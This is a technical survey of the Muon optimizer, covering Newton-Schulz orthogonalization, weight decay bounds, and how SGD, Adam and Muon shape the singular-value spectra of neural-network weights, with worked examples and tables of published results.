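Muon uses Newton-Schulz iteration because computing a full SVD for every matrix at every step would be far too slow. The iteration uses only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, and Jordan and colleagues found that it runs stably in a 16-bit number format. It first divides the momentum by its Frobenius norm, so that all singular values lie between 0 and 1, and then applies a polynomial several times.

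The polynomial can change singular values without computing them. If X = USVᵀ, then XXᵀX = US³Vᵀ, because the inner factors VᵀV and UᵀU cancel. So

aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X = U(aS + bS³ + cS⁵)Vᵀ

Each pass applies p(x) = ax + bx³ + cx⁵ to every singular value and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. The coefficients must move every starting value towards one.

Applying p(x) = 3x − 3.2x³ + 1.2x⁵ five times takes a singular value of 0.01 to 0.03, 0.09, 0.27, 0.74 and then 1.19. The last value overshoots one, and further steps would bring it back towards one. A singular value of 0.0001 also roughly triples at each step, but reaches only about 0.024 after five, so its direction enters the update at about a fiftieth of the strength of the other. A singular value of exactly zero stays at zero under any polynomial with only odd powers.

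Each step multiplies small singular values by about a, so the other coefficients hardly affect them. Bernstein and Newhouse had suggested the classical iteration 1.5x − 0.5x³, which multiplies small values by only about 1.5. Jordan and colleagues found that errors of up to about 0.3 in the final singular values did not hurt training, so they searched for coefficients that make a as large as possible while keeping the results between 0.7 and 1.3. The search gave 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, which they apply five times.

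Later users refined this recipe. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, uses five different polynomials in sequence. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, DeepSeek-V4 applies Jordan and colleagues' polynomial eight times, then 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵ twice. The table shows the results of applying each published recipe, and the example above, to the same two starting values.

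| Iteration | 0.01 becomes | 0.0001 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3x − 3.2x³ + 1.2x⁵, five steps | 1.19 | 0.024 |
| 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, five steps | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Jordan and colleagues, five steps | 0.70 | 0.048 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, five steps | 1.02 | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek-V4, ten steps | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The singular values of a real Muon update are only approximately equal. Most are around one, but the weakest directions stay weak unless the developer runs more Newton-Schulz steps. Kim and Oh prove in *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz* that Muon with a few of these steps approaches a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, at the same rate as exact orthogonalization, up to a constant factor that quickly approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. This result does not guarantee that the weak directions reach singular values near one.

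Orthogonalization increases the arithmetic in a training step by at most a fraction Tm/B, where T is the number of Newton-Schulz steps, m the smaller dimension of the matrix and B the number of tokens in a batch. This bound is 0.7% for a NanoGPT run with m = 768 and B = 524,288, and would be 0.5% with the width and batch size of Llama 405B. These figures leave out communication between processors, which becomes significant when developers split a matrix across many of them.

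### Momentum spectra from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Whether five Newton-Schulz steps are enough depends on how small the singular values of the momentum get. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* measured them in seven GPT-2-style language models with widths from 512 to 2,560. In each model, it tracked 24 momentum matrices, for the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and the two feed-forward matrices at each of four depths. It recorded the singular values after dividing each momentum matrix by its Frobenius norm, as Muon does before the iteration.

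In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, each momentum matrix had one singular value much larger than the rest, often by a factor of ten or more, and the others were close to zero. This is the best support so far for the claim that raw updates are close to low-rank, but the model was trained with Muon, so it is not evidence of what SGD or Adam would have produced.

After a short initial phase, the median and other quantiles of the spectra also stayed at stable values. These values were smaller in larger models, following clean power laws in model size M. In layers up to about three quarters of the way through the network, they scaled as roughly M^−0.25, so a model 32 times larger has singular values a little less than half as big. The decline was much steeper in the final layer, up to M^−0.96 for one of the feed-forward matrices.

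Dividing by the Frobenius norm accounts for much of the mild decline. The squares of the normalized singular values sum to one, so if the shape of the spectrum stays fixed, each value shrinks as one over the square root of the width. The width grows fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, which would reduce the values to 45% of their original size, compared with 41% under the M^−0.25 law. The decline in the final layers is much steeper than this, so the shape of the spectrum must also change there, with the weak directions shrinking relative to the strong ones.

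The study then extrapolates to a 300-billion-parameter model. It focuses on the median singular value because, in an ablation, orthogonalizing only the stronger half of the directions did little harm. For a query matrix three quarters of the way through the network, the predicted median is 0.0014, which the NanoGPT polynomials raise to about 0.64. For the output matrix of the final attention layer, the predicted median is 0.00005, which the same polynomials raise only to about 0.025. Half of that matrix's directions would receive almost no update, whereas DeepSeek-V4's ten steps would bring the median close to one.

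This prediction extrapolates about a hundredfold beyond the largest model measured and assumes the same architecture. It may also overstate how well iterations that use less compute would work. In the study, keeping only the top quarter or tenth of the directions in each update lowered the median of the momentum spectrum below its value under full Muon. An iteration that misses many directions could therefore shrink their singular values in the momentum, making them even harder to orthogonalize.

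### The scale factor and the parameters left to Adam

The scale factor γ adjusts the size of the orthogonalized step to the shape of the matrix. PyTorch offers three choices. The default follows Jordan and colleagues and multiplies the step by √(fan-out/fan-in) or by one, whichever is larger. Bernstein's version removes this lower limit and so matches the spectral condition exactly. The third, from Moonshot AI, multiplies by 0.2 times the square root of the larger dimension.

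| Fan-in → fan-out | Jordan | Bernstein | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 → 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 1,024 → 4,096 | 2 | 2 | 12.8 |
| 4,096 → 1,024 | 1 | 0.5 | 12.8 |

Moonshot's factor is based on the size of the update's entries instead of its spectral norm. A 1024-by-1024 orthogonal matrix has entries of typical size 1/32, so multiplying it by 0.2 × 32 gives entries of about 0.2, close to those of an AdamW step. According to PyTorch, users can then keep the learning rate and weight decay they had tuned for AdamW. But the factor grows with the square root of the width, so the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to the inverse square root of the width for the spectral condition to hold.

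Muon updates only some of a network's parameters. Biases and other vectors have no singular directions to equalize, so an ordinary optimizer, usually AdamW, updates them. Jordan and colleagues also use AdamW for the embedding matrix, which turns words into vectors, and the output head (the unembedding matrix), because Muon did worse on both. Bernstein and Newhouse argue that the embedding layer needs a different norm from the spectral norm because each of its inputs is a vector with a single entry of one and zeros elsewhere. For the output head, Jordan and colleagues cite only their experiments. They also orthogonalize the query, key and value matrices separately instead of as one stacked matrix, because this trains transformers better.

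The embeddings and output head of a "Muon-trained" language model are usually trained with Adam, which matters when interpreting singular values. In such a model, a quality score that uses only the final layer's weights, like the one Wilson and colleagues derive, therefore measures weights trained with Adam.

### How weight decay bounds the weights

The orthogonalized step controls how far the weights move at each step, and weight decay controls how large they can become. The decay is "decoupled", meaning that the optimizer shrinks the weights directly by a factor of 1 − ηλ instead of adding a penalty to the gradient. With γ = 1 and an update of spectral norm at most one, the triangle inequality gives

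‖Wₜ₊₁‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖Wₜ‖ + η

If ‖Wₜ‖ is at most 1/λ, the right-hand side is at most 1/λ − η + η = 1/λ, so the norm never rises above 1/λ. If it starts above 1/λ, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ. A scale factor γ raises the bound to γ/λ, and the overshoot of Newton-Schulz raises it by up to about another fifth.

Chen and colleagues prove this bound for any optimizer whose updates have a bounded norm, but which norm is bounded depends on the optimizer. Muon caps the spectral norm of the weights, while Lion, which steps along the signs of the momentum's entries, caps their largest entry at 1/λ. Under Lion's cap, the spectral norm can still reach 1,024/λ at width 1,024.

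Chen and colleagues then show that Muon belongs to a family of methods called Lion-K. These methods replace the sign function in Lion with the gradient of a convex function K (or a subgradient, where K has a kink). If K is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the result is Lion. If K is the nuclear norm, the gradient is UVᵀ and the result is Muon. General results for the family suggest that Muon with weight decay is a method for minimizing the loss over weight matrices whose spectral norm is at most 1/λ. Chen and colleagues prove that it converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for this problem, provided that the loss is smooth, the learning rate falls towards zero on a suitable schedule and the gradient noise vanishes.

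Their proof implies that if the gradient at the final point still has r non-zero singular values, then at least r singular values of the weights equal exactly 1/λ. The gradient can remain non-zero because the bound stops the weights from moving further in the direction that reduces the loss. If the remaining gradient had full rank, all the singular values of the weights would equal 1/λ. If the gradient is zero, the weights can have any spectrum within the bound.

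Chen and colleagues tested the bound on several image and language models. In an image classifier trained with λ = 2, singular values that started above the ceiling of 0.5 dropped below it within about 400 steps and stayed there. Such strong decay is unusual. The language models in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* used a weight decay of 0.01, which puts the ceiling at 100 before any scale factor. At their learning rate of 0.01, an excess above the ceiling would take about 7,000 steps to halve. The bound is therefore loose in ordinary training and cannot by itself explain flat weights. UT Austin's *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King*, a shorter account of the same theory, notes that weights starting below the ceiling may grow towards it.

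Other methods constrain the weights directly. Manifold Muon, which Bernstein described in 2025, keeps the columns of each weight matrix orthonormal, so all its singular values equal one throughout training. Ordinary Muon does not guarantee this. When WᵀW = I, a small step ΔW keeps the columns orthonormal to first order only if WᵀΔW + ΔWᵀW = 0. Manifold Muon looks for the best step that satisfies this condition within a spectral-norm limit, then projects the updated weights back onto the set of matrices with orthonormal columns. The Lion-K framework also allows softer constraints. With one choice of K, which Chen and colleagues try on a toy problem, the optimizer penalizes large singular values instead of capping them.

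### Who trains with Muon

The first evidence for Muon came from training-speed contests. Jordan and colleagues cut the record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one graphics processor, and they improved the NanoGPT speed record by a factor of 1.35. They argue that such contests test an optimizer better than a typical paper's comparison with AdamW does, because competitors have a strong incentive to tune the old method well. Seven different researchers set the next 12 NanoGPT records, all with Muon.

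Their 2024 post left open whether Muon would work for models of more than 20 billion parameters. Developers have since used it to train much larger models. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* lists Kimi-K2 from Moonshot AI, GLM-5 from Z.ai and DeepSeek-V4 from DeepSeek, citing the developers' reports. It also cites Liu and colleagues at Moonshot, who found in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. Qiu and colleagues measured a smaller advantage, a factor of 1.4, on smaller models. All three developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough computer memory can compute the singular values of a large Muon-trained model.

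## How singular values grow under SGD, Adam and Muon

The singular values of a weight matrix build up over thousands of optimizer steps. To first order, each step changes a singular value by an amount that depends only on the step and on that value's singular vectors. This is why SGD, Adam and Muon build up the singular components of the same matrix in different orders.

### The growth rule

Take one singular value σᵢ of W, with output direction uᵢ and input direction vᵢ. Multiplying Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ by uᵢᵀ gives σᵢ = uᵢᵀWvᵢ. When the optimizer adds a small step ΔW, all three factors change:

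Δσᵢ ≈ (Δuᵢ)ᵀWvᵢ + uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ + uᵢᵀW(Δvᵢ)

The first term equals σᵢ(Δuᵢ)ᵀuᵢ. This is zero to first order, because uᵢ keeps length one and so can only move at right angles to itself. The last term vanishes for the same reason, which leaves

Δσᵢ ≈ uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ

The matrix Z = UᵀΔWV is the step ΔW written in the weight matrix's singular directions. Its diagonal entries change the singular values, and its off-diagonal entries rotate the singular directions.

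For example, let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. Adding 0.1 to the first diagonal entry raises the larger singular value to 3.1. Adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries instead gives singular values of 3.005 and 0.995 and turns the singular directions by about 3 degrees.

With a scale factor of one and exact orthogonalization, Muon keeps uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ between −η and η, so no singular value can change by more than the learning rate η in one step, however large the gradient. Equal changes to the singular values can make the spectrum flatter or less flat. Adding 0.5 to singular values of 10 and 1 lowers their ratio from 10 to 7, while subtracting 0.5 raises it to 19. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* derives a sign criterion for flattening in an idealized version of Muon.

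### The isospectral share

The isospectral share ρ of a step is the fraction of its squared Frobenius norm that leaves the singular values unchanged to first order:

ρ = 1 − Σᵢ(uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ)² / ‖ΔW‖²_F

Goyal and Ramkumar introduced this measure. They derived it by treating the matrices that share W's singular values as a curved surface and projecting the step onto the directions tangent to that surface. If the singular values of W are distinct and non-zero, this projection sets the diagonal of Z to zero.

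A step that only rescales W, such as weight decay, has an isospectral share of 0. A random step on an n-by-n matrix has a share of about 1 − 1/n (0.9987 at width 768), because only n of its n² entries in the singular basis lie on the diagonal. Real shares are also very close to 1, so Goyal and Ramkumar plot −log(1 − ρ) to make the differences visible.

Singular values still change when the share ρ is close to one. A full-rank Muon step on an n × n matrix has squared Frobenius norm nη², so a singular value typically changes by η√(1 − ρ) per step, or 0.036η when ρ = 0.9987. Over a thousand steps, these changes would add up to 36η if they all had the same sign, but only about 1η to first order if their signs were random.

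The first-order rule also omits the second-order effect of small rotations on the singular values, as in the 3.005 of the example. This effect accumulates and matters when many steps point in unrelated directions. Starting from a zero matrix, a thousand random orthogonal steps produce a matrix whose largest singular value is about 63η.

In Goyal and Ramkumar's language-model runs, every optimizer put more of its update into the weights' own singular basis than a random step would. The isospectral share rose during training for all of them, fastest at the end, while the learning rate was falling. The diagonal part of the update acted mostly on the largest singular values under AdamW and almost evenly on all of them under Muon.

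### Two modes under gradient descent and Muon

A small linear network shows how these differences affect the order of learning. The network computes y = BAx, where A and B are weight matrices. The data contain two modes, each linking one input direction to one output direction, with target strengths of 10 and 1. At the start of training, the singular vectors of A and B line up with the modes, and BA has a strength of 0.001 in each.

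Write a and b for a mode's singular values in A and B, s = ab for its strength in the product and S for its target. The squared error for that mode is ½(S − ab)², so gradient descent in continuous time gives

da/dt = b(S − ab) and db/dt = a(S − ab)

The growth of each factor depends on the size of the other, so a mode grows faster the stronger it already is. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and

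ds/dt = 2s(S − s)

While s is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2S, which is 20 for the strong mode and 2 for the weak one. Each mode reaches half its target at t = ln(S/0.001 − 1)/(2S), which is 0.46 for the strong mode and 3.45 for the weak one.

Idealized Muon orthogonalizes the gradient of each matrix. The gradient of A has singular values b(S − ab), one per mode, and orthogonalization replaces each with one. Every factor therefore grows at the same constant rate until its mode reaches the target:

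s = min((√0.001 + t)², S)

The strong mode now needs 2.20 units of growth to reach half its target and the weak one needs 0.68, so the weak mode finishes first.

| | Strong mode (target 10) | Weak mode (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, t = 0.46 | 5 | 0.0025 |
| Gradient descent, t = 0.69 | 9.9 | 0.004 |
| Gradient descent, t = 3.45 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Muon, t = 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Muon, t = 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
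| Muon, t = 2.20 | 5 | 1 |

Only the ratio of the two modes' times can be compared between the methods, because a learning rate means something different in each. Under gradient descent, the weak mode takes 7.5 times as long as the strong one to reach half its target. Under Muon, the strong mode takes 3.3 times as long as the weak one. Both runs end with the strong mode at strength 10 and the weak mode at 1.

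Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give the proofs for any number of modes. They credit the gradient-descent result to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) and the Muon result to Vasudeva and colleagues. Gradient descent learns the strongest modes first, which they call a simplicity bias because the network passes through low-rank solutions on the way to the full one. Muon lacks this bias, which can help or hurt when the training data contain a misleading cue.

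The result assumes idealized training on the full data set in continuous time, with no momentum and exact orthogonalization. It also assumes that the inputs are whitened, so they vary equally and independently in every direction, and that the weights start close to zero. The singular vectors of both matrices are assumed to line up with the modes throughout training.

The alignment assumption is the least realistic. It puts every step entirely on the weights' own singular pairs, so the isospectral share in this example is 0, whereas in real networks it is close to 1. Dragutinović and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that singular vectors tend to align with the data early in training when the weights start small, but that result is for gradient descent. In their analysis of attention, they concede that it fails for idealized Muon, which grows every direction equally, so the strongest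 never dominates. However, when they simulated the linear network from small random weights without imposing alignment, the singular values closely followed the theory for both methods.

With discrete steps, Muon can have trouble settling once a mode reaches its target, because orthogonalization scales the small remaining gradient up to full size. In the simulations, the singular value then oscillated around its target, even with momentum. The network still converged to the correct solution, but Dragutinović and colleagues suspect that Muon may be less robust at high learning rates in harder problems.

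The analysis extends to a simplified attention layer with no softmax, in which each head contributes a product of three factors (query, key and value). Gradient descent learns the heads one at a time. Each head barely grows for a time of about 1/(λ²ε), where λ is the variance of the input direction it learns and ε is its starting size. Idealized Muon grows all the heads together. The strength of each head rises as t³, and the time to finish is proportional to λ^(−1/3) when the context is long. With equal starting sizes, gradient descent learns a direction with ten times the variance about 100 times faster, while Muon learns it only about twice as fast.

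### Why Adam has no simple rule

Apart from the effect of momentum, SGD and Muon updates have the same singular vectors as the gradient. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which generally changes the singular vectors. Adam's effect on a singular value therefore depends on how the singular vectors are oriented relative to the coordinate axes, which usually correspond to individual neurons.

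Suppose a 2-by-2 gradient has singular values 10 and 1, and the layer's weights have the same singular directions. If these directions lie along the axes, the gradient is diagonal. Adam without its running averages takes the sign of each entry, which gives the identity matrix, the same step as Muon's. If both directions are turned by 45 degrees, the gradient has 5.5 on its diagonal and 4.5 elsewhere. Its sign matrix is then all ones, with singular values 2 and 0, so Adam's whole step goes to the mode with singular value 10.

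| Change in strong and weak modes, per unit of learning rate | Directions along the axes | Directions turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Muon | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Adam, averages off | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |

In the turned case, if the model is a single linear layer trained with squared error, the weak mode starts to grow only once the remaining error in the strong mode has fallen from 10 to 1. Adam then learns the modes in the same order as SGD, but at different relative speeds.

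The axis-aligned case holds only if the off-diagonal entries are exactly zero, because the sign function turns any noise in them, however small, into a full-sized step. In a 768-by-768 matrix, each of the 589,056 off-diagonal entries would move as far as the 768 diagonal ones. Adam's running averages reduce this problem, since a gradient entry that keeps changing sign has an average that is small relative to its typical size.

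Goyal and Ramkumar trained language models whose attention output matrices started at zero. Under AdamW, these matrices gained rank slowly and were still gaining it when training ended, and the early updates lay almost entirely in the weights' own singular basis. Muon can make such a matrix full rank in a single step. Goyal and Ramkumar use this difference to explain the effect of warmup, which means starting with a small learning rate and raising it. Warmup lowered AdamW's final validation loss from 3.468 to 3.396 but raised Muon's from 3.280 to 3.309. The explanation is plausible, but warmup also protects AdamW from its unreliable early estimates of gradient size, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

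### Spectra of real networks under SGD and Adam

Most of the measurements predate Muon. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) studied two-layer networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Gradient descent and SGD with small learning rates left the weight spectrum unchanged. A large learning rate produced an outlier whose singular vector aligned with structure in the training data. Adaptive methods, the family that includes Adam, produced heavy-tailed spectra along with lower test error.

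*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of the earlier surveys. It covers every weight matrix in an image classifier trained with SGD and momentum, and in an image generator, a speech recognizer and a transformer language model trained with AdamW. In all four, the top singular values grew much faster than the rest, and effective rank fell in nearly every matrix. The top singular vectors also settled into their final directions earlier than the lower ones.

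Yunis and colleagues compute effective rank as the entropy of the singular values divided by the number of singular values, without exponentiating the entropy. A matrix whose singular values are all equal scores 0.065 if it has 64 of them and 0.012 if it has 512, so scores are comparable over time within a matrix but not between matrices of different sizes. They attribute block patterns in their plot of the image classifier to differences in layer size, and the formula alone would produce such patterns.

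To test which singular values mattered, they removed either the top or the bottom half from every matrix except the final layer. Networks that kept only the top half performed close to the originals. This test is coarser than that of Staats and colleagues, who found that the very smallest singular values can matter in feed-forward matrices.

The linear theory predicts that the output directions of one layer in a deep linear network match the input directions of the next, as A and B do in the two-mode example. Yunis and colleagues, however, found only a weak match among the top directions. This match appeared early in training and then became more diffuse. Unequal growth therefore occurs in real networks without the alignment used to derive it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a thesis that restates the study, makes this one of its main conclusions.

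Weight decay strengthened the fall in rank in all four networks, but too much of it collapsed the weights. Decay alone cannot lower the rank, because it shrinks every singular value by the same factor and so leaves both stable rank and effective rank unchanged. The rank probably falls because the gradient keeps rebuilding the directions that reduce the loss, while the others fade. In a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, strong decay produced a sudden drop in validation error just as the weights became low-rank. Neither happened when the network was trained without decay on little data.

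A weight matrix's high rank may reflect the training data as well as the optimizer. Yunis and colleagues trained a simple network on CIFAR-10 photographs with either true or random labels. It reached zero training error in both cases, but its inner layers had much higher rank with random labels.

### How outliers emerge from the random bulk

*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) tries to explain how a few large singular values separate from the random bulk. It treats SGD as adding a growing signal to an initially random matrix, and identifies the separation with the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition, a threshold effect in random matrix theory. For example, training might add an independent rank-one piece of strength θ to a large square random matrix whose singular values lie between 0 and 2. If θ is at most 1, the largest singular value stays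 at 2 and no outlier appears, so the matrix can contain a learned direction that can't be detected from its singular values. If θ is greater than 1, an outlier appears at θ + 1/θ, or 2.5 when θ = 2.

The assumption that updates are independent of the initial weights is a simplification, because gradients are computed using those weights. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for this dependence in a theory of deep linear networks, where the updates are low-rank and correlated with the random initial weights.

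Gradient noise also shapes the spectrum. *From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) models SGD as a gradient step plus random noise of equal strength in every direction. The gradient moves each singular value according to the growth rule, while the noise pushes neighbouring singular values apart. This repulsion is a standard result, but the constants in the paper's printed equation are wrong. For a one-by-one matrix, whose singular value is the absolute value of its entry, the equation gives an outward push that does not exist.

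They compared the model with small networks trained by SGD. The spectrum matched the Marchenko-Pastur curve at the start, and by batch 400 a shoulder of larger singular values had formed outside it. The model's predictions tracked the top eight singular values of one layer well until about batch 300, when the tail began to form. They suggest the later errors arise because real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others.

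Olsen and colleagues' formula does not support their further claim to explain the heavy tails that quality scores rely on. The distribution they derive for the squared singular values falls off exponentially at the upper end, which is faster than any power law. Their fits also predict significantly fewer large singular values than they observed. *From Spikes to Heavy Tails* states that heavy-tailed weight spectra still lack a theoretical explanation, and investigates which conditions produce them in two-layer networks.

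## The view that Muon flattens trained weights and learns more for it

In the two-mode network, Muon finished learning the weak mode before the strong one. Wang and colleagues think something similar happens in language models, with rare facts corresponding to the weak mode. They argue that some of a transformer's matrices store facts as a sum of separate pieces, and that Muon strengthens every piece at the same rate. The trained matrices then have a flatter spectrum than they would under Adam, and the model learns rare facts sooner.

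### Facts as outer products

A fact in this theory links a subject and a relation to an object. "The United Nations headquarters" and "is located in", for example, lead to "New York City". Let e be a vector of length one that encodes the subject and relation, and let o be a vector that encodes the object. The outer product oeᵀ is then a rank-one matrix that turns e into o, and a matrix can hold many facts as a sum of such terms:

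W = o₁e₁ᵀ + o₂e₂ᵀ + o₃e₃ᵀ + …

If the e vectors are at right angles to one another, multiplying W by e₁ returns exactly o₁, because the other terms are zero. Earlier research traced much of a language model's knowledge to the feed-forward matrices and the value and output matrices of attention. Some researchers edit single facts by changing these weights.

If the o vectors also have length one and are at right angles to one another, the sum is the singular value decomposition of W. Each fact is one singular component, and its singular value is how strongly the matrix holds that fact. A 768-by-768 matrix that holds 768 facts equally strongly is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, so its spectrum is flat. If it held ten of those facts ten times as strongly as the others, it would have ten outlying singular values.

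The gradient has the same form. Early in training, a fact that appears 100 times as often as another contributes about 100 times as much to the gradient, so the gradient's singular values are roughly proportional to how often the facts appear. SGD therefore strengthens the common fact about 100 times faster, while Muon strengthens both at the same rate. Adam's behaviour depends on how the vectors are oriented relative to the coordinate axes. Wang and colleagues support the argument with theorems about a one-layer model and an experiment on rare biographical facts, which Muon learned much better than Adam.

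The one-to-one match between facts and singular values requires the vectors to be orthogonal. Wang and colleagues found average angles near 90 degrees for 3,000 facts in five layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. This is weaker support than it seems, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. At most 768 vectors can be exactly orthogonal in 768 dimensions, and a large language model knows far more facts than any of its matrices has dimensions, so facts must share singular directions. A flat weight spectrum in a real model therefore shows that the matrix uses all its directions about equally, but not that it holds every fact equally strongly.

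### Which matrices gain from Muon

If the argument is right, Muon should help most in the matrices that store facts. Wang and colleagues tested this on a 160-million-parameter NanoGPT model trained on web text for 10,000 steps. In each run they used Muon for some hidden matrices and Adam for the rest, and they tested both ungated and gated feed-forward blocks. The ungated kind has an input matrix and an output matrix, and the gated kind adds a third matrix whose output multiplies the input matrix's output entry by entry.

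The table gives the final validation loss, where lower is better. The percentages show how much of the gap between all-Adam and all-Muon training each combination closed.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Loss, ungated | Gap closed | Loss, gated | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden matrices | 3.565 | 100% | 3.513 | 100% |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% | 3.531 | 95% |
| Output and feed-forward | 3.604 | 89% | 3.563 | 86% |
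| Value and feed-forward | 3.670 | 71% | 3.719 | 45% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% | 3.687 | 53% |
| Feed-forward output only | 3.702 | 62% | 3.784 | 27% |
| Feed-forward input only | 3.717 | 58% | 3.792 | 25% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% | 3.852 | 9% |
| None (all Adam) | 3.924 | 0% | 3.884 | 0% |

Using Muon on only the value, output and feed-forward matrices recovers nearly all of the advantage. Using it on the query and key matrices, which determine the positions in the text an attention head looks at, adds little. In these models, the query and key matrices have exactly as many parameters as the value and output matrices, so size does not explain the difference. The same pattern appeared in a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

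One alternative explanation is that Muon made the query and key matrices unstable, which hid its benefit. Moonshot AI had reported that attention scores could grow steadily when it trained its large models with Muon. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded the largest score in each of their model's 12 layers, before the softmax turns scores into attention weights. These scores stayed between 5.6 and 8.4, with no sign of runaway growth.

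The percentages should not be added together, because much of the gain from using Muon on one matrix could also have come from using it on another. In the ungated model, Muon lowers the loss by 0.03 when used only on the query and key matrices, 0.16 only on value and output, 0.21 only on the feed-forward input and 0.22 only on the feed-forward output. These gains sum to 0.62, but using Muon everywhere lowers the loss by only 0.36. The query and key matrices contribute little whether they are the first to switch to Muon (0.03) or the last (0.02).

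In the gated model, Muon on the value and feed-forward matrices did worse than Muon on value and output alone, which is odd if the feed-forward block is one of the main parts to benefit. Wang and colleagues also emphasize the feed-forward output matrix, but returning the input matrix to Adam there gave a higher loss (3.583) than returning the output matrix (3.568). The losses have no error bars, so differences this small may be noise.

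### How flat the trained weights are

Wang and colleagues summarize each weight spectrum by its effective rank, top-10 energy, SVD entropy and quartile ratio, all based on squared singular values. SVD entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank divided by the logarithm of the number of singular values, so it runs from 0 to 1. The quartile ratio is the squared singular value at the 75th percentile divided by the one at the 25th. The table gives approximate values of these measures for three 768-by-768 matrices and adds stable rank, which Wang and colleagues do not use.

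| Measure | All values equal | Random Gaussian matrix | One value of 10, the rest 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD entropy | 1 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Effective rank | 768 | 466 | 510 |
| Top-10 energy | 1.3% | 5% | 13% |
| Quartile ratio | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Stable rank | 768 | 192 | 9 |

The matrix in the last column has an obvious outlier, yet it counts as flatter than a random matrix on three of the four measures. Only top-10 energy and stable rank reveal the outlier in the table. A Muon-trained matrix can therefore count as flat on most of these measures and still have the outlying singular values that interpretability tools are used to find.

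Wang and colleagues tracked the four measures during training over ten random seeds. In the value, output and feed-forward matrices, Muon's weights were flatter than Adam's from the start of training, in both the gated and the ungated model. Muon's curves hardly varied between seeds, while Adam's varied a lot and fluctuated during training. The larger model again had higher SVD entropy and effective rank under Muon.

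Muon also flattened the query and key matrices, even though it barely lowered the loss there. Wang and colleagues reply that these matrices do not store facts, so there is no reason for a flat spectrum to help them. This is consistent with their theory, but it implies that a flat spectrum does not by itself produce a better model. Whether flatness helps depends on what the matrix does, which cannot be determined from its spectrum.

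*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), Moonshot AI's report on its 16-billion-parameter model Moonlight, had already included a spectral analysis. Wang and colleagues write that their own results "differ fundamentally" from it and give three reasons. They separate the matrices by function, while Liu and colleagues pool them. They study how much Adam's results vary between random seeds. Their models are dense, while the Moonshot analysis centres on mixture-of-experts models, which split the feed-forward block into many parts and use only a few for each word. These reasons concern what each team chose to measure and do not imply that Muon leaves the weights of a mixture-of-experts model less flat, so the two analyses may not conflict.

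More recent measurements also show flatter weights under Muon, though the effect may be modest. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) tracked the query, key and value matrices of a small language model during pretraining and found higher stable rank and SVD entropy under Muon in all three. However, *NuMuon* (2026) reports that Muon-trained language-model weights stay far below the maximum possible stable rank, and that the feed-forward matrices have only somewhat higher stable rank than under AdamW.

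The activations also had a higher effective rank under Muon. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) averaged this rank over 12 layers. In GPT-2 it was 16.0 under Muon and 11.1 under Adam. In a small vision transformer it was 6.9 under Muon, 3.4 under SGD and 1.9 under Adam. In GPT-2, though, the ten strongest directions still carried 83% of the activations' energy under Muon, compared with 86% under Adam.

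### Networks for three-dimensional shapes

*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* provides evidence from outside language modelling. A network is equivariant if transforming its input, for instance by rotating it, transforms its output correspondingly. The researchers trained three architectures on ModelNet40, a set of 3D shapes represented as point clouds. EGNN has equivariance to rotations built in, while DGCNN and PointNet are mainly designed so that the order of the points does not matter. For each optimizer, the researchers chose the learning rate and weight decay by grid search, then trained with four seeds and recorded the best checkpoint from each run. They also tested the networks on a corrupted version of the data.

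| Architecture | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, Muon | Gain, clean data | Gain, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9% | 82.1% | +5.2 | +4.4 |
| PointNet | 84.5% | 87.2% | +2.7 | +3.0 |
| DGCNN | 87.1% | 89.1% | +2.0 | +2.6 |

Muon's weights had higher stable rank and effective rank at most layers of the other two networks, as they did in EGNN. The activations followed the same pattern, with roughly twice the effective rank in EGNN's final layer. The difference in rank was smaller in DGCNN, which also gained the least accuracy. This is consistent with flatter weights improving accuracy, but three architectures are too few to establish a trend, and the study claims no causal link.

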